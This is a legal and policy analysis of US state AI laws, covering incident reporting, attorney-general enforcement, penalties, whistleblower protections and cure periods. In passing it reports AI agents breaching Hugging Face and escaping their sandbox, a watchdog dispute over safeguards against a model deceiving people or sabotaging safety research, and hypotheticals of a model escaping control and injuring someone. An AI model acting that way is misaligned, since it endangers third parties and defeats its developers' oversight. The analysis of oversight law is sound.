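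From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have had the attorney general publish California's annual summary. The enacted law instead has the emergency office send it to the legislature and the governor. So few companies train frontier models that a useful description of one incident might identify the developer, which gives officials a reason to write very little.

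The lack of a public record makes compliance hard to judge, because it could mean that there have been no qualifying incidents. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. What the public knows about the Hugging Face breach comes mostly from the companies involved and from investigators to whom OpenAI gave access. According to Mission Local, those investigators could study only 18 days of activity and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded.

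### Is data-breach law a closer model?

Every state has a law requiring companies to disclose certain thefts of personal data. If someone steals the records of 2,000 Colorado patients from a clinic, the clinic must notify the patients and the attorney general within 30 days, unless it investigates and finds that misuse has not occurred and is not reasonably likely. This duty doesn't depend on proof that a patient lost money. Colorado's AI act used these laws' standard phrase, "without unreasonable delay", but set a deadline longer than 30 days.

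The frontier laws' short deadlines come from the same field. A 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, such as power plants, calls for operators to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a serious incident has occurred, and protects their reports from public records requests. California's vetoed SB 1047 also had a 72-hour limit, and its phrase "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" reappears in the New York and Illinois laws. Cybersecurity law is therefore a much more likely source than Colorado's notice. It's also a better model for urgent events. An agency that learns of an attack on one hospital can warn others within hours, whereas a lender may need weeks to find out whether a gap in its loan approvals is discrimination.

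But the frontier legislators left out the most useful part of breach law, which is that the theft itself triggers the duty to notify. Colorado's developer notice was also better in this respect, because likely harm was enough to trigger it. Both kinds of law also require notice to people who can protect themselves, whether patients or other deployers. If a developer discovers that its model has broken into another company, none of the frontier laws requires it to tell that company.

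AI agents do unwanted things constantly, so a wider reporting duty could produce thousands of trivial reports and cause a small state office to miss a serious incident. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The risk of too many reports is a good argument against reporting every unwanted action, but a weak one against reporting stolen weights or a model that has escaped its developer's control, since both should be rare. Arnold and Llerena would make both reportable even if no harm results, and would allow more time to report events that need no emergency response.

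OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the breach (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al.) also lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the state's remaining tasks. California's legislature would have to make the change itself, because SB 53 doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services add new kinds of incident, and the Department of Technology's annual review covers the definitions of frontier models and developers but not of a critical safety incident.

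## Enforcement by the attorney general alone

A developer that hides a critical safety incident breaks the law, but it pays nothing unless someone takes it to court. The attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, is the main enforcer of both Colorado acts and all three frontier laws. Voters elect the attorney general in all four states.

Exclusive enforcement means that only the attorney general may sue over a violation of an act. Legislators make three separate choices here, which are easy to confuse:

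- They can deny individuals a private right of action. If a lender fails to send a notice that the act requires, the applicant then can't sue over the missing notice.
- They can exclude other public enforcers, such as district attorneys and regulators.
- They can block suits under other laws or leave them alone. Exclusive enforcement doesn't block them by itself, so the applicant can still sue the lender for discrimination under civil rights law.

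| Law | Private suits under the act | Other public enforcers | Suits under other laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado 2024 Act | None | None | Unaffected |
| Colorado 2026 Act | None | None | Preserved, with new rules on dividing fault |
| SB 53 | Whistleblowers only | None for the act's own penalties | Unaffected |
| RAISE Act | None | A state office, for registration and fees | Unaffected |
| Illinois Act | None | None | Very probably unaffected |

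### What "only" and "may" allow

Colorado's legislators were the most explicit about leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone. District attorneys normally share responsibility for enforcing the state's Consumer Protection Act, but the 2024 Act overrode that rule. It also ruled out private suits while preserving every existing claim. Under the 2026 Act the attorney general again has exclusive enforcement authority, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, and companies remain exposed to claims under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act.

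In AGORA's copy of California's SB 53, the state recovers the act's civil penalty in an action "brought only by the Attorney General." That wording restricts only suits for that penalty, and the act has no general clause against private suits. Even so, California courts rarely let individuals sue under a statute unless the legislature clearly intended it, so a member of the public almost certainly can't sue a developer under SB 53 for failing to publish a framework.

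California's Unfair Competition Law may offer a way around this, because it treats a violation of almost any other law as unfair competition. District attorneys and some city attorneys can sue under it for up to $2,500 per violation, and a person who lost money because of the violation can ask for a refund or a court order. California's consumer privacy act has a clause that bars private plaintiffs from basing such suits on violations of the act, but SB 53 has no such clause. A developer would argue that the word "only" in SB 53 shows that legislators wanted a single enforcer. A district attorney would have the better argument, because "only" refers to SB 53's own penalty and the bill leaves existing remedies intact. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

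SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted in 2025 or later that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, therefore can't write its own frontier law, though its city attorney might still sue under state law.

The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act provides that the attorney general "may bring a civil action", which does not deny that power to anyone else, but a separate clause provides that the act creates no private right of action. People whom a developer misleads may still be able to sue under another law. Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026) explains that under New York's FAIR Business Act only the attorney general can sue over unfair or abusive conduct, while private suits over deceptive practices remain. A New Yorker who paid for a model because of a false safety claim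 might therefore have a case.

Illinois's enforcement scheme is the closest to Colorado's. Latham & Watkins describes the state's attorney general as the act's exclusive enforcer and notes that the act creates no private right of action. A state agency collects the developers' disclosure statements and fees. Ordinary suits under older law very probably survive in Illinois too, because courts seldom read a new statute as abolishing existing claims unless it does so clearly.

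### New York's oversight office

New York is the only one of the four states with a second public enforcer, a new office in its Department of Financial Services called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. It registers large frontier developers, charges them for its costs and can write rules. If a large developer doesn't register or gives false information, DIGIT can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day and collect any unpaid fees. It must give notice and hold a hearing before imposing the penalty, but it doesn't have to go to court.

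The daily penalty is small, but DIGIT's power to write rules could matter a great deal. The California agency that oversees SB 53 has no such broad authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. DIGIT may consider requiring, for example, more information after an incident or copies of each developer's framework. The attorney general can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to transmit a document "required to be published or transmitted under this article", and a document that DIGIT requires by rule would probably count. If so, DIGIT could, without new legislation, widen what the attorney general can penalize. In Colorado, by contrast, the attorney general both writes and enforces the rules.

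A drawback of splitting the work is that the official who can sue isn't the first to receive incident reports. California's emergency office may pass them to "appropriate state agencies" but doesn't have to, while DIGIT must consider sending them to the attorney general. Illinois avoids this problem because its attorney general will receive each report directly.

The lack of a link between the emergency office and the prosecutor matters most when a report is late or misleading. Suppose a developer in California learns of an incident on March 1 and reports it on April 10, well past the deadline, but falsely says it discovered the incident on March 30. Officials at the emergency office may have no reason to doubt that date. A prosecutor already reading the company's internal messages for another case could spot the false date at once, but only if she had the report.

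### Duties without a matching penalty

SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose several duties on every frontier developer, but their main penalties apply only to large ones. Both penalty clauses cover four violations by "a large frontier developer": failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and violating its own framework.

A laboratory with $400 million in revenue could therefore break the law twice without risking the $1 million penalty if it learned that its model had escaped control and injured someone, told nobody, and announced that the model had a perfect safety record.

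Older laws partly fill the gap. New York's attorney general can use Executive Law section 63(12), a general statute, to ask a court to stop a business that repeatedly acts illegally. In California, the attorney general or a district attorney could try suing under the Unfair Competition Law, but its maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53. False statements to customers may also violate consumer protection law.

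California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. That is a good reason to give those companies fewer duties, but not to impose a duty without a penalty. A maximum penalty that rose with revenue would have protected small laboratories from ruinous fines and still given them a reason to report.

### Whistleblowers can sue in California

California made one clear exception to enforcement by the state. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against a covered employee, meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If a developer retaliates, the employee can sue, and if she wins, the court can order the developer to pay her legal fees.

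SB 53's whistleblower section protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information shows a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. She may take the information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The section doesn't protect disclosures to journalists.

If a researcher tells the attorney general that her laboratory skipped tests it had promised, and the laboratory fires her a month later, she has to show in court that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The laboratory then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. If the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the laboratory would have fired her because of budget cuts alone, the laboratory loses, although 60% would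 be enough under the usual civil standard.

A covered employee who is dismissed can also get a court order quickly. A judge must issue a suitable order if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and must consider whether the dismissal would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force while the developer appeals.

This right applies to every frontier developer, so it is one of the few parts of SB 53 that meaningfully constrain the $400 million laboratory. But the researcher can sue only over how her employer treated her, so she can't ask the court to make the laboratory run the tests.

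The definition of a covered employee is also narrow. A billing engineer who sees an alarming message isn't covered, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government. The engineer has less protection if the danger he reports breaks no law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

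The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. Workers in New York can instead use the state's general whistleblower statute, which lets them sue and covers former employees and contractors as well as current staff. New York's general law may offer better protection to employees outside the safety team.

### How large are the penalties?

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amount depends on how severe the violation was.

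| Violation | Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, any violation | $1 million | 0.2% |
| RAISE Act or Illinois Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% |
| RAISE Act or Illinois Act, later violation | $3 million | 0.6% |
| RAISE Act, a full year without registering | $365,000 | 0.07% |
| New York's 2025 text, first violation | $10 million | 2% |
| New York's 2025 text, later violation | $30 million | 6% |
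| Colorado 2026 Act, no notice to 1,000 applicants | $20 million | 4% |

Every large frontier developer has more than $500 million in revenue, so these percentages are upper limits. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.002%, or roughly ten minutes of revenue. New York's legislators originally wanted penalties ten times as high. Mondaq traced the reduction to Governor Hochul's signing announcement, which gave the lower figures before the legislature had amended the text. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose models, so the maximum rises with a large company's turnover.

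Colorado's penalty is up to $20,000 per violation, and its Consumer Protection Act treats a violation as separate for each consumer or transaction involved. One violation for each of 50 applicants could therefore bring a penalty of $1 million, the highest in California's frontier law. If the lender used its scoring tool on 1,000 applicants and notified none of them, the maximum would be $20 million. If it also rejected 400 of them without the required explanation, that could add $8 million. A court could award far less.

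The count is less clear for the software company. If it sold one lender a tool with inadequate documentation, it might have committed one violation for the sale or 1,000 violations, one for each applicant the tool scored. The statute's wording supports both readings, so the maximum penalty could be $20,000 or $20 million.

The frontier laws have no rule for counting violations. A developer that releases five models without a filter it promised in its framework has probably committed five violations, with penalties of up to $5 million in California and $13 million in New York. A developer that publishes no framework for a year may have committed only one violation. New York's legislators set a daily penalty for failing to register, which suggests that they didn't intend the $1 million penalty to accrue daily.

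From January 2027, one act can also break several states' laws. A false statement about catastrophic risk could cost a large developer $1 million in each of the three states with frontier AI laws, or $7 million in total for a repeat offender. Even $7 million is only 1.4% of $500 million.

Such amounts are too low to change some decisions. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue might expect a new model to bring in $50 million a year, or about $4.2 million a month. If it has promised in its framework to do a month of extra testing before release, skipping the testing would gain it about $4.2 million in earlier sales. It would risk a penalty of at most $1 million in California, which it would pay only if the attorney general found out, sued and won. The developer might still keep its promise for other reasons, since a proven violation would embarrass it and help anyone who later sued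 it for negligence.

### Enforcement so far

An attorney general has so far been able to enforce only SB 53, because the duties in the other laws have not begun.

The first prominent allegation came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the company was "confident" it had complied. OpenAI argued that the safeguards were necessary only when a high cybersecurity risk came together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and said its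 tests and internal experts had found that the model lacked this ability.

OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have fixed unclear rules before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, didn't find the wording ambiguous.

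A court could decide this dispute either way. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they also hesitate to impose penalties under unclear rules. The Midas Project had no right to sue, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Ten months later there appears to be no public ruling, so other developers still don't know how strictly California will read their frameworks.

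The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 drew a stronger response. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November. The suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

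Bonta also called the company a public nuisance, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported. This type of claim is centuries older than SB 53, and it suits the case well because the state doesn't have to show that the breach met the definition of a critical safety incident, which state officials thought it did not. The state can also ask the court to order the company to end the danger, while SB 53's enforcement section provides only for monetary penalties. The court will have to decide whether a doctrine developed for problems such as blocked roads and foul smells applies to the testing of AI models.

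New York Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit (ASSET) on November 17. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, assist other investigators in her office and draft policy proposals, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will head the unit. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the unit was still hiring and that DIGIT had opened its registration portal on November 10.

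Attorneys general outside California, New York and Illinois have acted under ordinary law. In a letter of August 3, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), fifteen of them told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes. They asked it to preserve its records and to stop testing its models' most advanced hacking abilities until it could show that it could test them safely.

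Eight states then filed coordinated suits on October 14, alleging that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing (Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*). Texas's suit concerns ordinary consumer harm, in this case harmful advice and addiction among children (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). The Florida attorney general's suit, brought under the state's deceptive practices act and for public nuisance, goes further. It seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable and asks the court to stop the company from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). If the court agreed, Florida would get a stronger remedy from a general consumer law than any of the three frontier laws provides.

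### Is one enforcer enough?

Supporters of exclusive enforcement want companies to face one consistent reading of the law. That argument was strongest for Colorado's 2024 duty of reasonable care, because thousands of private plaintiffs could have asked different judges to decide what care required. It is weaker for a duty to publish a document. Exclusive enforcement within each state also does nothing to prevent the "patchwork of conflicting state laws" that a White House official complained about in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). From 2027, three attorneys general will enforce nearly identical frontier laws, while others use consumer protection statutes that set no particular standard for frontier models.

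Companies also fear a flood of private suits, and that fear can be realistic. Illinois's 2008 law on biometric data lets individuals claim $1,000 or $5,000 per violation without proving a loss. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that White Castle, a hamburger chain, could face a separate claim for every scan of an employee's fingerprint. The company estimated its possible liability at more than $17 billion. The following year, legislators limited each worker to one recovery.

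A lender that forgot to send thousands of notices could face the same problem if each applicant could claim a fixed sum. Frontier developers are much less exposed because there are only a few of them and a missing framework injures nobody in particular. Few people could claim damages unless legislators set a fixed amount. A right to seek only a court order, not money, would attract few opportunistic lawsuits.

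Critics doubt that one office has enough staff. Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee on September 21, a little over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect. ASSET will also help enforce laws on suicidal chatbot users, children's safety and intimate images. The Colorado Attorney General is writing rules for both the 2026 Act and a separate chatbot law that starts on the same day. In a November survey cited by StateScoop, 75% of states' chief information officers called insufficient staffing a major challenge. These officers mostly manage the government's own use of AI, so the figure is only indirect evidence about prosecutors' staffing.

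Understaffing is a bigger problem for enforcing algorithmic discrimination laws than frontier AI laws. Colorado's attorney general can't inspect every lender, landlord and employer in the state. The people they reject have the strongest reason to complain, and private suits under older law help by letting them bring claims themselves. In 2025, the judge in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, let job applicants proceed together with a claim that the company's screening software discriminated by age. An attorney general enforcing a frontier AI law has only a handful of companies to watch, so a dozen staff might be enough if several of them understood the technology.

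The more serious objection to exclusive enforcement of the frontier laws is political. An elected attorney general may sue for publicity, or spare a company that employs many voters. Philip Weiser publicly criticized Colorado's 2024 Act, which he alone would have enforced, and his successor takes office in January 2027, days after the new act begins to apply. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has other business with OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that the company's conversion to a for-profit involved an agreement with his office. Nothing suggests that this made Bonta lenient, and he has since sued the company. But an attorney general's inaction matters more under the frontier laws than under the discrimination laws. Applicants can still sue a biased lender for discrimination if he ignores it, but until people have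 died, there may be nobody else with a claim against a developer that breaks its own framework.

California's Private Attorneys General Act offers a model for backing up the attorney general. Under the Act, a worker who finds a violation of labor law notifies a state agency and can sue on the state's behalf if the agency doesn't take up the case within 65 days. A frontier AI law could similarly let a watchdog group ask a court to order compliance after the attorney general had declined to act, with the group recovering only its legal costs. The Midas Project could then have got an answer from a court about GPT-5.3-Codex. Judges would have to screen out weak cases, and developers would need protection for secret safety information.

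In New York, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill at the end of October that offers a different remedy. Known as RAISE Act 2.0, it would let the attorney general ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including a model's deployment in the state. DIGIT could limit the computing power that developers use for training, and state-licensed examiners would check the companies' risk assessments, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). An order that delayed a release would worry a developer far more than a $3 million penalty. The bill would also give the state better evidence, but the attorney general alone would still decide whether to seek such an order.

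## Cure periods

Some laws require the attorney general to warn a company before suing it. The warning starts a cure period, a set time in which the company can fix the violation to avoid a penalty or lawsuit. Colorado's 2026 Act and Texas's HB 149 give companies 60 days, while the three frontier laws have no cure period.

Suppose the lender forgets to tell 400 applicants that it used a scoring tool. A cure period is only one of several rules that might spare it a penalty:

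- Under a cure period, the attorney general finds the missing notices and writes to the lender. If the lender fixes the problem in time, the state can't sue.
- Under a defense like the one in the Colorado 2024 Act, the lender has to find the mistake itself. The state can still sue, and the lender must then prove that it found and fixed the violation.
- A grace period comes before the duty begins, so a lender that sends no notices during it has violated nothing.
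- An attorney general can always decide not to sue. The lender can ask for that leniency but can't insist on it.

The defense rewards a lender for checking its own files before anyone complains. A cure period gives the lender less reason to check, because the state will point out the problem and allow time for a fix, even if the lender never checked.

### Origins in privacy law

California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gave businesses 30 days to fix a violation after the attorney general notified them. The law put unfamiliar duties on thousands of businesses, and many were bound to make honest mistakes. In July 2021 Attorney General Rob Bonta reported that 75% of the businesses his office had notified complied within the 30 days. The rest were still within that period or under investigation. The cosmetics retailer Sephora missed its deadline and paid $1.2 million in 2022.

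If the purpose is to help businesses learn new rules, the cure period should end once they have had time to learn them. California's voters ended the guaranteed 30-day cure period in the state's privacy law, effective in 2023. Colorado's 2021 privacy act gave businesses 60 days to cure violations, but that provision expired on January 1, 2025. Connecticut's 60-day provision expired at the same time, and its attorney general now decides case by case whether to offer a chance to cure. The cure periods in Virginia's and Texas's privacy laws have no end date.

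### Colorado dropped the cure period and then restored it

Senator Rodriguez's 2024 bill followed Connecticut's design. As introduced in the Colorado General Assembly, the bill required the attorney general or a district attorney to give 60 days' notice between July 2025 and June 2026 if an opportunity to cure was "warranted". After that, they could decide whether to allow a cure by considering the number of violations, the company's size and complexity, the nature of its business, the likelihood of injury to the public, the safety of people or property, and whether a human or technical error had probably caused the violation. Connecticut's privacy act lists the same six factors in the same order, except that it refers to data processing instead of business, so this device almost certainly came from privacy law.

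The introduced bill also had a separate defense for companies that found their own violations. To use it, a company had to fix the violation, notify the enforcer and supply evidence that it had mitigated any harm, all within 60 days of discovery. Legislators then removed the cure period and loosened the defense. The Colorado General Assembly's signed text still required a company to fix the violation it found, and to follow a recognized risk framework, but set no deadline and didn't require notice or evidence of mitigation. A lender that first learned of its missing notices from the attorney general could not have used this defense, and the state could have sued it the same day.

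The 2026 Act has no defense for violations that a company finds itself, but it restores the 60-day cure period. The enacted text requires the attorney general to send a notice before any enforcement action "if a cure is deemed possible", a phrase that also appears in Colorado's privacy act. The state may sue only if the company fails to cure the violation within 60 days of receiving the notice.

The attorney general doesn't have to offer a company a chance to cure if he can show that it violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. The act doesn't define "repeatedly." Colorado counts violations by applicant, so one software fault that keeps a lender from sending 400 notices causes 400 violations. If those count as repeated violations, the lender would lose its right to a cure period over a single fault, and the period would protect very few companies. A more sensible reading is that a company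 repeats a violation when it makes the same mistake again after correcting it.

The exception for knowing violations gives companies a reason not to audit themselves. A lender may lose the 60-day cure period if it audits itself, finds that notices are missing and takes three months to act, but it keeps the period if it never does an audit.

The act doesn't define a cure either. The lender might only repair its website so that future applicants get the notice, or it might also write to the 400 people it missed. Another Colorado statute, *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 6-27-206*, is stricter. It gives a company 30 days to cure and requires it to state under penalty of perjury that it has fixed the violation and made any necessary changes to its policies, with supporting documents. The attorney general could require something similar through rules under the 2026 Act.

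Legislators also seem to have changed the effect of a cure before passing the bill. *SB 26-189* (Armstrong and Vivek, 2026), the legislative staff's analysis of an amended draft, describes a cure as ruling out civil penalties but not a court order against future violations. The enacted text doesn't make that distinction, so a successful cure apparently prevents the whole suit. If a violation comes to light during an existing enforcement action, however, a cure within 60 days of written notice is only a mitigating factor that the court may consider when it sets the penalty.

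The cure provision expires on January 1, 2030. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, it covers actions that begin before that date, so whether it applies depends on when the lawsuit begins rather than when the violation occurred. An attorney general who discovers a violation in mid-December 2029 could wait three weeks and sue without notice. From January 2028, the attorney general must tell legislators every year how many cure periods the office offered and how many companies failed to cure their violations in time. Those figures should help legislators decide whether to extend the provision.

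Texas's cure period has no end date. To cure a violation, a company must fix it, document how it did so and change its policies to prevent another. HB 149 also sets a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the court finds curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it finds incurable. Unlike Colorado, Texas lets companies cure knowing violations. That is odd because the law bans AI discrimination only when it is intentional, so every company that breaks the ban gets a warning first.

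| Law | Cure period | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado 2021 privacy act | 60 days, if a cure is possible | Ended January 1, 2025 |
| Colorado 2024 bill as introduced | 60 days, if warranted | June 30, 2026, then at the enforcer's discretion |
| Colorado 2024 Act as signed | None; defense for violations the company finds and cures | Not applicable |
| Colorado 2026 Act | 60 days, if a cure is possible; not guaranteed for knowing or repeated violations | January 1, 2030 |
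| Texas HB 149 | 60 days | No end date |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and Illinois Act | None | Not applicable |

### Partial substitutes in the frontier laws

Neither AGORA's copy of SB 53 nor the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act contains a cure period. The Illinois General Assembly's text of the signed act also lets the attorney general seek a penalty without warning the developer. The Illinois act does give developers a grace period, because its provisions on frameworks and audits don't take effect until 2028. The Daily Herald reported that legislators moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 while amending the bill.

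Some provisions of the frontier laws serve part of the purpose of a cure period. All three let a developer amend an incident report if it discovers more after filing. A developer in New York can therefore report what it knows within 72 hours and correct the details later. An amendment doesn't excuse a late report, or one that omitted something the developer already knew.

New York and Illinois cap the penalty for a first violation at a third of the maximum for later ones, while California has a single maximum. A developer still has to pay for a first violation, whereas a company that cures under Colorado's law pays nothing. All three frontier AI laws tie the penalty to the severity of the violation, and a judge might consider a violation less severe if the developer repaired it quickly, but only Colorado's 2026 Act expressly lets the court consider a cure.

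The registration rules come closest to a cure period. New York's daily penalty for failing to register, which requires notice and a hearing, stops growing once the developer files its disclosure statement or corrects false information in it. A developer that files ten days late risks a $10,000 penalty. The signed Illinois act lets the state's emergency management agency impose the same penalty, so Illinois, like New York, has a second public enforcer for registration.

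Illinois's auditors may also recommend improvements, which a developer could make in the 30 days before it must publish the audit results. But fixing a violation doesn't erase it, and the attorney general can use the published report to decide what to investigate.

### Four violations with 60 days to cure

If California added Colorado's cure period to SB 53, including the exception for knowing or repeated violations, the benefit would depend on what the developer did wrong.

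**A missing part of a framework.** A large developer publishes a framework that omits how it secures unreleased model weights. If the developer has good security and forgot to describe it, it can publish the missing part within a week, and the delay does little harm. If it has no such security, it must also build it, because SB 53 requires developers to implement their frameworks as well as publish them. Sixty days may be too short to build serious defenses against theft, but the notice would have exposed the weakness.

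Suppose a developer learns on March 1 that its model escaped control and injured someone, but wrongly concludes that the event doesn't qualify as a critical safety incident. The report is due on March 16. The attorney general hears about the event from an employee and sends a notice on June 1, and the developer reports on July 31, the last day of a 60-day cure period. The state gets the report 137 days late and can't seek a penalty. The developer has supplied the missing information, but too late for officials to use it in March. In New York, a 60-day cure period would be twenty times as long as the 72-hour reporting deadline and would largely replace it. Under wording like Colorado's, an attorney general could avoid this result by deciding that lateness can't be cured.

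A developer might falsely announce that its model gives no meaningful help with pathogens, although its own tests suggested otherwise. It could publish a correction in a day, but the correction might not reach everyone who relied on the claim, such as a university that gave its students access to the model. The cure period would also cover few such statements, because a deliberate lie would fall within the exception for knowing violations, and SB 53 already excuses a false statement made reasonably and in good faith. That leaves only careless claims, which the developer believed without good reason.

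A developer might promise in its framework to do a month of pathogen testing before each release, then release a model after a week. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can withdraw the model, finish the tests and add any safeguards they show to be necessary, but it can't take back dangerous help that users have already received. If it published the weights, it can't withdraw the copies, and finishing the tests would only show how serious the mistake was.

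The developer might also try to cure this violation by rewriting its framework to require only a week of testing. The frontier laws let developers weaken their frameworks, so a cure clause would have to specify that changing a framework doesn't cure an earlier violation of it.

### Does it matter that catastrophes cannot be cured?

A cure period applies to a violation, and most of the violations that the frontier laws penalize are paperwork failures, such as a missing document, an unreported incident or, in Illinois, a missing audit. A developer can commit several of these without injuring anyone, and it can still contribute to a disaster after completing all the paperwork. The usual argument against a cure period in a frontier law, that nobody can undo a catastrophe, is true but concerns the harm rather than the violation.

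Violations of algorithmic discrimination laws can also cause permanent harm. If a lender explains its refusal two months late, the applicant may already have lost the house she wanted to buy. Colorado's legislators still gave the lender a chance to cure the violation, because they wanted to get companies to comply from then on, not to undo every loss.

The argument against cure periods holds for some violations, such as releasing the weights of an untested model or concealing a danger that is still growing, because the developer can't repair them by doing later what it should have done earlier. That is a reason to exclude these violations from a cure period, as Colorado's condition that a cure be possible would allow, but not to refuse one to a developer whose framework is missing a page.

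### Better reasons for leaving it out

Cure periods don't appear in the findings of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so any explanation of why legislators left them out of the laws is partly guesswork. Three reasons are more convincing than the argument about catastrophe.

Frontier laws cover few companies, and most of those with heavy duties can afford good lawyers. Legal Examiner's *Illinois New AI Law Starts January 2027* gives Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as examples. These companies don't need a warning letter to learn what the law requires, while a landlord who uses a tenant-screening tool in Colorado might. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald, although it gave them no chance to cure violations.

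A developer that has just become large has a better claim to extra time. If a conglomerate buys a small laboratory, the laboratory's revenue now includes that of its new affiliates, so it arguably becomes a large frontier developer and immediately needs a framework under California law. Illinois gives new large developers 90 days before the audit duty begins but has no matching rule for frameworks. A grace period for newly covered developers would solve this problem without excusing established ones.

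The penalties are also low. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that the state's attorney general, Kwame Raoul, said at the signing of the Illinois Act that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough". A cure period would often reduce the penalties to nothing. Suppose a developer can save $400,000 by omitting required work, and the attorney general has a 50% chance of noticing and winning the maximum penalty of $1 million. The expected penalty is $500,000, so complying is cheaper. With a cure period, the developer could wait for a notice, do the work then and pay no penalty. The exception for knowing violations would prevent this only if the attorney general could prove that the developer omitted the work on purpose. In Colorado, by contrast, the lender's single software fault could bring a penalty of up to $8 million for 400 missing notices, so a warning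 protects it from a penalty far out of proportion to the mistake.

The best reason not to allow a cure period for incident reports is that information loses value with time. SB 53's findings call for "timely and accurate information" and describe prompt incident reports as essential for public authorities. A cure period would weaken the incentive to report promptly. It would also start too late to help, because the attorney general can't send a notice without knowing about the incident.

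This reason is much weaker for an incomplete or unclear framework, where a formal notice could be useful. If California had published a notice in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, other developers could have learned within weeks how the state interprets an ambiguous framework. California could get most of this benefit from a 30-day cure period that covered only missing or unclear documents and required the attorney general to publish each notice. The cure period should not cover incident reports, false statements or releases. The attorney general can already send informal warning letters, but SB 53 doesn't require him to send or publish them.
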